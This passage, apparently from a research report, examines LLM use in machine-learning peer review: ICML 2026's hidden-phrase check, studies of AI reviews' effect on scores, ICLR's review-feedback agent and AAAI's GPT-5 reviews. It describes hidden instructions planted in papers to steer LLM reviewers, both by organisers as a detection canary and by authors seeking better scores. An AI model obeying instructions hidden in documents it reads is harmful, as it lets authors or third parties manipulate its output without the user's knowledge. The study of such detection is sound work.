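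ICML's check would not flag a review that an LLM reworded without having the paper, because the hidden instructions are in the paper. EditLens could flag such a review because it judges only style. A reviewer flagged by EditLens can also argue that their natural style resembles an LLM's, whereas a review is very unlikely to contain both of ICML's phrases by chance, since they are drawn from 170,000.

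The same check flagged nearly 1,000 of the roughly 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, or about 2.9%. ICML took no action on these because reviewers under that policy could upload the paper, and a match doesn't show whether they used the LLM to polish their own review or to write it. We would expect a higher rate from people who were allowed to use LLMs, but most reviewers had some say in their policy, so the difference between 1.5% and 2.9% doesn't measure how much the ban reduced LLM use.

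Both percentages are lower bounds. If LLMs followed the instructions 80% of the time, the 795 flagged reviews would correspond to about 990 reviews with pasted LLM text, or 1.9%. This estimate still excludes reviewers who used an LLM only to explain the paper, because their reviews would contain no pasted LLM text. ICML says the check may catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes in the result. The method was also public for almost the entire review period, so some reviewers may have changed their behaviour.

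These figures therefore don't refute Pangram's 21% for ICLR. If 21% of permissive-policy reviews had been unedited LLM answers to an uploaded PDF, a check that worked 80% of the time should have flagged about 17% of all permissive-policy reviews, but it flagged 2.9%. So that practice was probably much rarer at ICML, at least among reviewers who could have known about the check. But Kim and colleagues studied the same conference with a randomized experiment, a Pangram scan of some reviews and an anonymous survey, and found signs of far more LLM use than the hidden phrases revealed.

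### Objections to the hidden text

NeurIPS adopted a similar check for its 2026 reviews, and much of the criticism came from its reviewers. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer objects that such a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages a conference's relationship with its reviewers. Shah replies that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers overwhelmingly supported ICML's use of them because they were tired of reviewers pasting in AI-generated text without any effort. That is an organiser's impression, but several people in Kim and colleagues' survey also praised the check. ICML had said in December that it would use automated tools to detect LLM use, so reviewers had some warning.

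Hidden text can also harm innocent authors. Auer at first rejected a NeurIPS paper because he thought its authors had inserted the instructions, and withdrew the flag only after finding similar text in a second paper. He suspects that other reviewers made the same mistake and never found out. NeurIPS says it told every reviewer who reported the text not to penalise the paper, but this helps only if reviewers ask before they judge it.

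The mistake is understandable, since conferences such as ICLR treat hidden prompts as misconduct when authors use them. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also forbids authors from using them and allows the organisers to reject all of an offender's papers. The organisers' hidden text also manipulates LLMs, but its purpose is to elicit two phrases rather than a better score. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, defends this distinction and suggests that a hidden marker may be the most ethical defence against LLM reviews. It also notes that ICML had already said it accepted hidden prompts meant to detect reviewers' LLM use.

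Other critics think the check targets the wrong problem. Sara Atito, an AI researcher who reviewed for NeurIPS, calls it a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't address the larger faults of peer review. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a reviewer under ICML's permissive policy argues that conferences should remove careless and hostile reviewers whether or not they use an LLM, because a ban slows down good reviewers without improving bad ones. ICML's case is based more on trust than on quality. Some authors had asked for reviews without LLMs and reviewers had agreed, so even a competent review written with an LLM would break that agreement.

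Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey called the check "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could avoid it. If they are right, the check will catch fewer people at later conferences, but that doesn't make the matches ICML found in 2026 less reliable.

### Rejecting a paper for its reviewer's conduct

The penalty also affected co-authors who had broken no rule. When ICML rejected a paper because of its reciprocal reviewer, they could not publish it there that year, however good it was. ICML accepted 26.6% of its submissions, so if the 497 papers were typical, about 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

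Before the deadline, the organisers Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues had warned in *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* that if a reviewer failed in their duties, all of that reviewer's papers might be desk-rejected. They reasoned that authors owe reviews in return for those they receive, so a group of authors whose nominated reviewer breaks the rules hasn't met that obligation. ICML could have been harsher, since its ethics rules allow it to reject the papers of any reviewer who violates the LLM policy, not only those of reciprocal reviewers.

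But co-authors had little chance to prevent a violation, because reviews are confidential and ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer. A senior author could remind a student to follow the rules but couldn't check whether the student had. The organisers urged research group leaders to be vigilant about the papers they submit, but authors can read their own group's papers before submission, unlike their co-authors' reviews. Removing the reviewer and barring them from submitting for a year or two would have punished the person responsible, though it might have deterred fewer people than the risk of getting their whole group's paper rejected.

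The rejections also created work for people outside those groups. ICML warned area chairs that they might have to replace the deleted reviews, and that reviewers whose own papers had been rejected might stop responding. Some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews, so other reviewers' work on them was wasted.

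## Whether AI use by reviewers changes scores and decisions

Authors have reason to care whether reviewers' use of AI affects a paper's chance of acceptance. Researchers have studied this using ICLR's public reviews and, in 2026, a randomized experiment at ICML.

### Scores and length at ICLR 2026

In Pangram's scan, reviews in which EditLens found more AI involvement tended to give higher scores. Plagiarism Today reads the averages off Pangram's chart as roughly 4.1 for fully human reviews and 4.4 for fully AI-generated ones. ICLR's scores go up in steps of two, so a gap of 0.3 would result if 15% of AI-labelled reviews gave a score one step higher than a human reviewer would have. The AI-labelled reviews were also longer, averaging 507 words compared with 424 for all other reviews, according to Baumann and colleagues.

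The relation was the opposite for submitted papers, which got lower scores when they contained more AI text. Emi contrasts this with earlier research in which LLMs preferred text written by LLMs, but the two findings don't conflict, because people wrote many of the reviews and the lower scores may mainly reflect their opinions. Emi suggests that authors often use AI as a shortcut and that their research is weaker as a result.

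*ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* mentions earlier community analyses in which AI reviews scored papers more harshly, but it doesn't name the analyses or give their numbers. It also describes a promising paper whose authors withdrew it after two very negative reviews that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated. This case is compatible with AI reviews giving slightly higher scores on average, since individual scores vary by far more than 0.3 points.

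Collecting AI reviews from authors' complaints can make such reviews look harsh, because authors have little reason to complain about flattering ones. Baumann and colleagues searched 159,775 author comments on ICLR 2026 papers and found 58 that accused a specific review of being AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and 2 fully human. The researchers treat this as independent support for Pangram's labels, but the labels were public for much of the discussion period, so some authors may have complained because they had looked them up.

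AI reviews can also have a higher or lower average score than other reviews when LLMs have no effect on scores. Suppose reviewers in one research area give an average of 4.6 and have an LLM write 30% of their reviews, while reviewers in another area give 3.8 and have an LLM write 10%. If each area has 1,000 reviews, the AI reviews average 4.4 and the others 4.15, because most of the AI reviews come from the area with higher scores. If the two areas swapped their rates of LLM use, the AI reviews would average 4.0 and the others 4.25.

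Emi concluded from the higher scores that reviewers had handed their judgement to the AI. But LLMs scoring papers on their own are much more generous than the AI-labelled reviews were. Baumann and colleagues had two LLM-based reviewing agents score 60 ICLR papers. The agent using GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and the one using Claude averaged 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. If every reviewer behind an AI-labelled review had copied scores like these, the average would have been far above 4.4. The gap of 0.3 would appear if between 9% and 15% of them copied the LLM's score and the rest scored papers as human reviewers do.

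That range is only a rough guide, because the agents used one prompt and a reviewer can ask a chatbot to be strict. But it suggests that many reviewers who let an LLM write the text still chose, or at least adjusted, the score themselves. A reviewer could also pick a low score first and have the LLM supply reasons for it.

### Comparing reviews of the same paper

Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes the differences between papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, did this for ICLR 2024 and 2025. They wanted to know whether reviewers who use LLMs are especially kind to authors who use them. They estimated the share of LLM text in each paper and review from its word frequencies and called it LLM-aided if the share was above 15%. The simple averages, on a scale from 1 to 10, suggested favouritism:

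| | Human review | LLM-aided review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

The researchers then looked only at papers that had received both human and LLM-aided reviews. The LLM-aided reviews scored 0.24 points higher than the human ones on human-written papers and 0.34 points higher on LLM-aided papers. The 0.10-point difference between those gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

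Most of the apparent favouritism towards LLM-aided papers came from leniency towards weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper at random, used its score as a measure of quality, and compared the remaining reviews. When the set-aside score was 3 or lower, LLM-aided reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on average than human ones. For better papers, the gap nearly disappeared. LLM-aided papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest, so they benefited more often from this leniency. One regression still showed extra leniency towards LLM-aided papers of middling quality, but the stricter comparison within papers did not.

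If the leniency mostly helps weak papers, it should change few decisions, because most of those papers would be rejected anyway. The leniency also makes scores less informative. Sharma and colleagues found that the reviewer's score was on the same side of the acceptance threshold as the final decision for 77.7% of human reviews and 73.8% of LLM-aided reviews.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern at ICLR 2026. They used the AUC to measure how well scores predict decisions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher average score than a randomly chosen rejected one, so an AUC of 0.5 means the scores predict decisions no better than guessing. On the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, the AUC was 0.822 for the human scores and 0.710 for the AI scores.

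Part of that difference arises because most of these papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of three scores is less noisy than a single score. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were 0.798 and 0.751, so the gap was less than half as large. Area chairs may also have discounted AI reviews, because ICLR told them which ones two detectors had flagged.

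The AI scores still helped predict decisions. Averaging all the reviews raised the AUC on the 8,015 papers from 0.822 to 0.884. Either the AI scores contained information about the papers that the area chairs also recognised, or the scores influenced the area chairs' decisions.

### Acceptance rates at ICLR 2024

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tried to measure that influence directly in *The AI Review Lottery*, which analysed all 28,028 reviews of the 7,404 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. They used GPTZero to identify AI-assisted reviews, a category that included mixed human and AI text. After subtracting GPTZero's 1.7% false-positive rate on reviews from earlier years, they estimated that at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted. About half of the papers received at least one such review.

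They first compared scores on 3,357 papers that had at least one AI-assisted review and two human ones. AI-assisted reviews scored 0.14 points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.19. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher in 53.4% of cases, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The gap was 0.45 points for papers that another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score, which fits the later finding about weak papers.

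To estimate the effect on acceptance, the researchers took each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review and looked for a similar paper with none. The second paper needed the same number of reviews, and all but one of its scores had to match the first paper's human scores. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. If several papers qualified, they chose the one whose abstract and reviews were most similar in content. They found a match for 2,580 of 2,619 papers.

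Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared human scores averaged at least 5 but less than 6, the difference was 4.9 points. ICLR accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers in the comparison group.

By a rough calculation, the higher scores could explain much of this. In Sharma and colleagues' model of ICLR decisions, one extra point on a paper's average score multiplies its odds of acceptance by about 28. If one of four reviewers gives 0.14 points more, the average rises by 0.035, and a paper's chance of acceptance rises from 73.6% to about 76%. The 4.9-point estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 9.2 percentage points, which includes an increase of this size.

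However, the evidence for any effect on acceptance is fragile. Russo Latona and colleagues calculated that a hidden difference between paired papers could undermine the result for borderline papers if it gave one paper in a pair a 52% chance, instead of 50%, of being the one with the AI-assisted review. Such an imbalance could easily arise if, for example, papers in fashionable areas attracted more reviewers who used ChatGPT. The researchers also tested seven groups of papers separately, and only the borderline group reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.024). A standard correction for seven tests would require a p-value below about 0.007.

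Comparing reviews of the same paper, as both studies did, also can't rule out that lenient reviewers are more likely to use an LLM.

### The randomized experiment at ICML 2026

Random assignment deals with this problem because it makes lenient and strict reviewers equally likely to be in either group. Kim and colleagues worked with ICML's organisers to randomly assign some papers and reviewers to either the conservative policy, which banned LLMs, or the permissive one. The experiment ran from the submission of full papers on 28 January 2026 to the announcement of decisions on 30 April.

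In the first part, ICML randomized the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either policy. It moved 1,686 of them (10%) to the conservative policy and left the other 15,191 under the permissive one.

| Outcome | Moved to conservative policy | Left under permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
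| Average review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The differences in acceptance, average score and average confidence are small enough to be due to chance. Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Leniency towards weak papers might not show up in an average, so Kim and colleagues also compared the full distribution of scores, and they found no significant difference.

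Papers under the permissive policy could still have reviewers who were under the conservative one, which makes the two groups of papers more alike. To check whether this had hidden an effect, the researchers sorted 12,297 permissive-policy papers by how many of their four reviewers were allowed to use LLMs, from none to all. Outcomes were similar regardless of that number.

The second part covered reviewers who had accepted either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. ICML randomly assigned 1,008 of them to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews within the 940 papers that had at least one review from each. The average score was 0.002 points higher under the permissive policy, with a 95% interval of −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews were 199 characters longer under that policy, and reviewers' confidence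 was again almost identical.

Area chairs also rated the reviews. In the first part of the experiment, they rated reviews under the permissive policy slightly higher, by 0.08 on a standardized scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but this difference halved when the researchers adjusted for length. In the second part, there was no difference. The ratings don't measure quality alone, because ICML told area chairs to give some reviews the lowest grade, including any that "appears to be fully LLM-generated". An area chair who suspected AI use might have marked down an otherwise useful review.

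### From the effect of a policy to the effect of AI use

The experiment randomized which policy reviewers were told to follow, not whether they used LLMs. If everyone had ignored the policies, scores would have been the same under both, even if LLM use had a large effect on scores. So it matters how much the policies changed LLM use.

Kim and colleagues ran 500 reviews from each randomized group of reviewers through Pangram. It rated 48.2% as human-written under the conservative policy and 35.4% under the permissive policy, and classed the rest as AI-generated or mixed. As the researchers point out, the policy changed what reviewers submitted, but the gap is only 12.8 percentage points. About half the reviews by people who were not supposed to use an LLM showed signs of one. A few of these people may have used only a grammar checker, which the ban tolerated but which sometimes leads Pangram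 to label a review as mixed.

Such a small gap means that a fairly large effect of AI use could be hidden in the nearly identical scores. Kim and colleagues don't estimate how large, but a standard method for experiments with imperfect compliance gives an idea:

effect of AI use = difference in scores between policies / difference in AI use between policies

Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.128 gives

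−0.067 / 0.128 ≈ −0.52 and 0.071 / 0.128 ≈ 0.55

So AI use could have lowered or raised a reviewer's score by about half a point on ICML's six-point scale without contradicting the experiment.

The calculation assumes that the policy affected scores only by changing whether a review had AI involvement, that forbidding LLMs led nobody to use one, and that Pangram measured the gap correctly. It also treats the gap of 12.8 percentage points as exact. With 500 reviews in each group, the true gap could be as small as 7 percentage points, in which case an effect of about one point on scores would be possible.

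Two other measures of AI use give narrower ranges, but both have problems. In a survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the conservative policy and 91.5% of those under the permissive policy said they had used an LLM, a gap of 69 points. Among the randomized papers, Pangram rated 58.8% of reviews as human-written for papers moved to the conservative policy and 37.0% for those left under the permissive one.

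| Source of the gap in AI use | Gap | 95% interval for the score difference | Possible effect of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, randomized reviewers | 12.8 points | −0.067 to 0.071 | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| Pangram, randomized papers | 21.8 points | −0.023 to 0.051 | −0.11 to 0.23 |
| Survey | 69.0 points | −0.067 to 0.071 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

The survey included many reviewers who had chosen their policy. People who dislike LLMs tended to choose the conservative policy and would have avoided LLMs anyway, so the 69-point difference probably overstates how much the policy changed the behaviour of the randomized reviewers. The survey also counted uses that leave no trace in the review text, such as asking a chatbot to explain a proof.

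The second row has a different weakness. Moving a paper to the conservative policy also changed who reviewed it, because people who preferred that policy could now make up more of its reviewers. If they were stricter or more generous than others, that would affect the scores whether or not anyone used an LLM. (The score interval in that row is calculated from the averages and standard deviations that Kim and colleagues report.)

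The first row is the safest, and it does not rule out the differences seen at ICLR. ICLR's 2026 scores ran from 0 to 10 and ICML's from 1 to 6, so Pangram's gap of 0.3 would be about 0.15 on ICML's scale. The 0.14 points in *The AI Review Lottery* would be about 0.08. Only the survey-based range would rule out a difference of 0.15, and none of the ranges would rule out 0.08.

The acceptance results are a better test of the older study. By Pangram's ratings, a paper left under the permissive policy had about 0.8 more reviews with AI involvement than a paper moved to the conservative one. If each of these raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 points, as Russo Latona and colleagues estimated for ICLR 2024, the permissive policy should have raised acceptance by about 2.6 points. Instead, acceptance was 0.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from about 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The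 older estimate therefore looks too high for ICML 2026, although the number of extra AI reviews is uncertain.

The experiment can measure the effect of AI use only for reviewers who changed their behaviour because of the policy, so it provides the least evidence about reviews written entirely by an LLM. Even the permissive policy didn't allow those, and someone determined to paste in a chatbot's review might have done so under either policy. The reviewers who did change may mostly have changed whether they had an LLM polish their text, which we wouldn't expect to affect scores much.

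### What reviewers said about their LLM use

The survey by Kim and colleagues is the most direct evidence of how people used LLMs. They ran it anonymously from 5 to 19 July 2026 and received 1,486 valid responses, 1,311 of them from people who had served as reviewers. Half of the reviewers said they had used an LLM at some point in the review process.

Under the conservative policy, 165 of 732 reviewers (22.5%) said they had used an LLM despite the ban. Under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy forbade. The table gives the share of reviewers under the permissive policy who reported each of several uses.

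| Use | Status under the permissive policy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | Not mentioned | 40.7% |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not mentioned | 22.8% |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Understanding or answering authors' replies | Not mentioned | 15.3% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |

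The figure for expanding notes matters for ICLR because Pangram labels nearly all expanded reviews as fully AI-generated. It shows that the practice is common, but it counts people rather than reviews, so a reviewer who expanded one bullet point counts as much as one who had an LLM write every review from notes.

Kim and colleagues also asked reviewers who had used LLMs whether any of that use might have been inappropriate, and analysed free-text answers from 527 of them. Those who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed too many papers, too little time or uncertainty about what the rules allowed. Some worried about their own independence, and one wrote that they may at times have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", which is how one would expect AI use to affect scores.

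About three quarters of the reviewers who used LLMs said the tools had improved their reviews, and 57% said they felt more confident in their evaluations. But the experiment found no sign of this extra confidence in the ratings reviewers gave on the review form. Users may have overestimated the benefit, or the policies may have changed LLM use too little for a difference to appear.

#### Who answered the survey

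Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and they were not typical. ICML gave Gold awards for good work to a quarter of its reviewers, but 41% of the respondents who answered a question about awards had one. Kim and colleagues reweighted the award groups to correct for this, and the rates barely changed, to 23.3% and 35.9%. Respondents may still have differed from other reviewers in other ways. For example, people who had broken the rules may have been less willing to answer questions, even anonymously, from a conference that had just rejected 497 papers over LLM use. Neither rate includes another 124 reviewers who weren't sure which policy they had been under.

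ICML's survey also excluded reviewers caught breaking the ban, which modestly lowers the 22.5% figure. If the survey left out all 506 reviewers caught through the hidden phrases, and 22.5% of the other reviewers under the conservative policy used an LLM, the rate including those 506 would be about 26%.

Non-response could matter much more. If the reviewers who didn't answer broke the ban twice as often as those who did, the true rate would be about 43%. Pangram's results suggest something like this is possible. Pangram rated only 59% of reviews as human-written even among reviewers who had asked for the conservative policy, and 47% among those who had accepted either policy and were put under the conservative one. The share of reviewers who used an LLM at least once should be higher than the share of reviews with AI involvement, so the 22.5% is probably much too low.

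### LLM use by area chairs

In the ICML survey, 75 of 160 area chairs said they had also used LLMs, mostly to polish their writing or to combine the views of several reviewers. The conference had given them no specific guidance on this.

Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial LLM use in about 49% of the meta-reviews at ICLR 2025. Across the 2024 and 2025 conferences, papers with an LLM-aided meta-review were more likely to be accepted than other papers in the same research area with the same average score and reviewer disagreement. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, the difference would be about five percentage points.

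This doesn't mean that LLMs led area chairs to accept papers. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for decisions, it accepted 19.1% of the papers, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%. Area chairs who simply followed its decisions would have accepted far fewer papers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs more often for papers they have already decided to accept, because an acceptance mostly requires a summary of the reviews, and write rejections themselves because these need more careful arguments. ICML's experiment can't settle this, because it randomized the policies for papers and reviewers but not LLM use by area chairs.

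## Conferences that gave AI an official part in reviewing

The reviewers in ICML's survey decided when to use an LLM, and authors usually had no way of knowing. A few conferences have instead run an LLM themselves and disclosed it. For its 2025 conference, ICLR used an LLM to comment on reviews before authors saw them. In 2026, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave every paper that entered full review an extra review written by an LLM.

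### ICLR 2025's feedback on reviews

Authors often complain about reviews that call a paper "not novel" without explaining why, and ICLR's Review Feedback Agent was meant to reduce such comments. The preprint *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) described the tool and a randomized trial of it, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026. Several of the researchers helped organise the conference, so they were partly evaluating their own work.

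Reviewers wrote and submitted their reviews as usual in October and November 2024. An hour after each selected review came in, the agent received its text and the paper's, but not the scores. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The developers did not want it to suggest new objections. It made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic:

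- Two "actors" separately listed problematic comments and suggested how to improve each one.
- An "aggregator" merged the two lists and dropped duplicates.
- A "critic" checked quotations and factual claims against the paper and removed trivial suggestions.
- A "formatter" paired each remaining suggestion with the reviewer's comment.

LLMs then ran four tests on the result. The feedback had to contain a suggestion and not just praise, address the reviewer and not the author, add something to what the reviewer had written, and follow the right format. If the feedback failed, the agent started again, and after a second failure the reviewer received no feedback. None of these tests checked whether the feedback was true, so its accuracy depended mainly on the critic. The developers also told the agent to point out a misunderstanding only if it was certain and could quote the relevant passage.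 It therefore rarely did, and most of its feedback was about vagueness.

In one case, a reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The agent pointed to results for Llama 2 in the paper, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer could ignore it.

#### Results of the trial

ICLR randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were selected for feedback. That put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. The agent posted feedback on 18,946 reviews. It found nothing to improve in another 2,692, and its feedback on the remaining 829 failed the tests.

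Reviewers revised 5,031 of the reviews that received feedback, or 26.6%, compared with 9.4% of the control group. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first leaves out reviews that were already good enough. If we count the whole feedback group and assume that nobody revised a review without feedback, the rate is

5,031 / 22,467 ≈ 22.4%

So the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points. Reviewers adopted 12,222 suggestions, according to an LLM's count. That is about two thirds of the suggestions given to reviewers who revised their reviews, but only about 18% of all suggestions.

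To find out whether the revisions improved the reviews, two AI researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. But the sample included only reviews that had received three or four suggestions and whose reviewers had adopted more than 60% of them. Zou and Thakkar say in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* that the feedback improved quality in 89% of cases, which is too broad, since most reviewers who got feedback changed nothing. Length may also have affected the judgements. Reviewers who revised after feedback added 80 words on average, and Thakkar and colleagues cite research showing that length biases people who rate reviews. Comparing random reviews from the two groups would have been a better test of the tool's overall effect on quality.

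The trial is more informative about scores and decisions. Average changes in scores did not differ significantly between the groups, either before or after authors replied. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of the others, and this difference wasn't significant either. Based on the group sizes, a rough 95% interval for the effect on acceptance runs from a decrease of 0.3 percentage points to an increase of 3.3. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but a small increase is possible, perhaps because authors find it easier to answer specific criticism.

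Authors' replies to reviews in the feedback group were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers were 5.5% longer. Thakkar and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, but it also gives people more to write and read at a conference that already struggles to find enough reviewers.

#### What the reviewers thought of it

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of these reviewers and interviewed nine. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, respondents rated both the feedback's relevance and their willingness to use such a tool again at about 4.5. Their ratings of whether the feedback was useful or constructive did not clearly differ from neutral. The researchers tested ten statements, so the two positive results could be due to chance.

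Most of the interviewees found the feedback generic. When one asked for an additional experiment, the agent suggested also asking the authors why they hadn't done it. The same reviewer disliked being corrected after finishing a draft and said of the agent, "It's like a critic." Others admitted it had made their reviews clearer or more polite but still didn't value it much. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because reviewers see judging the paper as their real work, and the agent helped only with expressing that judgement. Several would have preferred help finding earlier research or understanding an unfamiliar field.

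The 51 respondents did not report feeling less responsible for their reviews, which is reassuring but weak evidence. The sample was small and unusually engaged, with 57% saying they had revised a review, more than twice the rate in the trial. More experienced respondents were less likely to have revised one, so the tool may help newcomers most, and ICLR has many of them.

### AAAI-26's labelled AI reviews

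AAAI (2025) announced its pilot in May 2025, promising that LLMs would not replace human reviewers, give scores or make decisions. Reviewing ran from August to November 2025, overlapping with ICLR 2026's. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls the pilot the largest deployment of AI reviews to date.

Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues built the system and describe it in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 to review all 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under $1 per paper. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the use of the model.

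#### How the system produced a review

In early trials, the LLM misread equations and tables when it had only a paper's PDF, so the developers also gave it a text version with the equations and tables written out. GPT-5 then went through the paper in five stages:

| Stage | What GPT-5 examined | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | The problem, the claimed contribution and whether the evidence supports it | – |
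| Presentation | Organisation and clarity | – |
| Evaluations | Datasets, comparisons and statistics | Running code |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms and figures | Running code |
| Significance | Novelty compared with published research | Web search |

GPT-5 combined its findings in a draft, compared the draft with the paper to find unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A smaller OpenAI model then checked the review for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and anything that revealed the authors' identities. People inspected the reviews it flagged. The smaller model didn't have the paper, so it couldn't check whether criticisms were correct. The committee or the paper's authors had to find any mistakes that GPT-5 missed in its own review.

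Biswas and colleagues tested the system on papers in which an LLM had planted 783 faults, such as an error in a proof or an inadequate comparison. The full system found 64%, while GPT-5 with a single prompt found 43%. Uploading a paper to a chatbot and asking for a review is closer to the single prompt, so AAAI's results may be better than what authors get from undisclosed AI reviews. The test did not measure how often the system objected to something that was correct. Faults planted by an LLM may also be easier for another LLM to spot than the ones researchers make.

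#### Its place in the decision

The AI review had no score or recommendation. Verma reports an experiment that supports leaving these out, in which GPT-5 accepted nearly two thirds of 137 papers from a conference whose acceptance rate was below 25%.

Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. According to AAAI's instructions, reviewers could see the other reviews, including the AI one, only once authors were invited to respond, so they had to form their first opinions without it. Senior committee members and area chairs could read the AI review earlier, when they chose which papers advanced to the second phase. Authors whose papers were rejected at that point received the reviews with the decision and could not reply. An error in an AI review could therefore have counted against a paper before its authors could correct it.

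AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so unlike ICLR, it had no control group for measuring the effect on decisions. In a survey, 13.8% of committee members who commented on an AI review said it had changed their view of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not.

#### What participants preferred and criticised

The survey collected 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine measures. The table shows the largest advantages that Biswas and colleagues report and all three disadvantages.

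| Measure | Difference in favour of AI reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points the respondent hadn't considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

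Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught.

People chose whether to respond, and few did. Authors sent only 575 responses about the 22,977 AI reviews. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so the combined averages compare different mixes of people. If authors rated every review 0.3 points lower than committee members did, AI reviews would appear 0.11 points better even if the two kinds were equally good. The different mixes can't explain the whole difference, because Biswas and colleagues also found a preference for AI reviews among authors alone.

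Verma notes that the study doesn't cover reviewers' own use of AI. If some of the human reviewers pasted in a chatbot's answer, the survey partly compared AAAI's system with other AI reviews.

Across 320 written comments, the most common criticism was that the AI reviews judged novelty and importance poorly. Respondents also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, factual errors and a shallow understanding of particular fields. Some objected to AI reviews on principle, and others worried that authors would start writing for the AI or that human reviewers would lose their skills.

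The factual errors included misread equations and tables, despite the extra text version. The AI reviews do not seem to have contained invented references, which ICLR found in many submitted papers. Biswas and colleagues ran the 1,356 citations in 100 AI reviews through GPTZero's citation checker and looked up the ten doubtful ones by hand. All ten works existed, though one citation named the wrong venue. The check didn't cover whether the cited works supported the reviews' points.

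### Private feedback for ICLR 2027 authors

Google's Paper Assistant Tool, based on its Gemini models, gives feedback on papers before reviewing begins. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) offered it free to ICLR 2027 authors from 11 to 18 September 2026. Each author could use it for one paper, and each paper could go through it once. Reviewers and chairs could not see the results.

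In a survey after an earlier trial at ICML, 35.4% of authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had led them to run new experiments. These figures come from authors who chose to use the tool and answer the survey. Andreas and colleagues warn that the tool can flag correct statements and miss real flaws.

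ICLR does not use the tool's feedback in its decisions, but authors can revise their papers in response to it, and reviewers then judge the revised version for themselves. A paper with a repaired proof should have a better chance of acceptance.

CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, is also piloting several AI-assisted tools for its 2027 reviews (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Tools in the CHI 2027 Papers Review Process*). Anna Cox also co-wrote the study of ICLR's reviewers.

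### How open use differs from an undisclosed AI review

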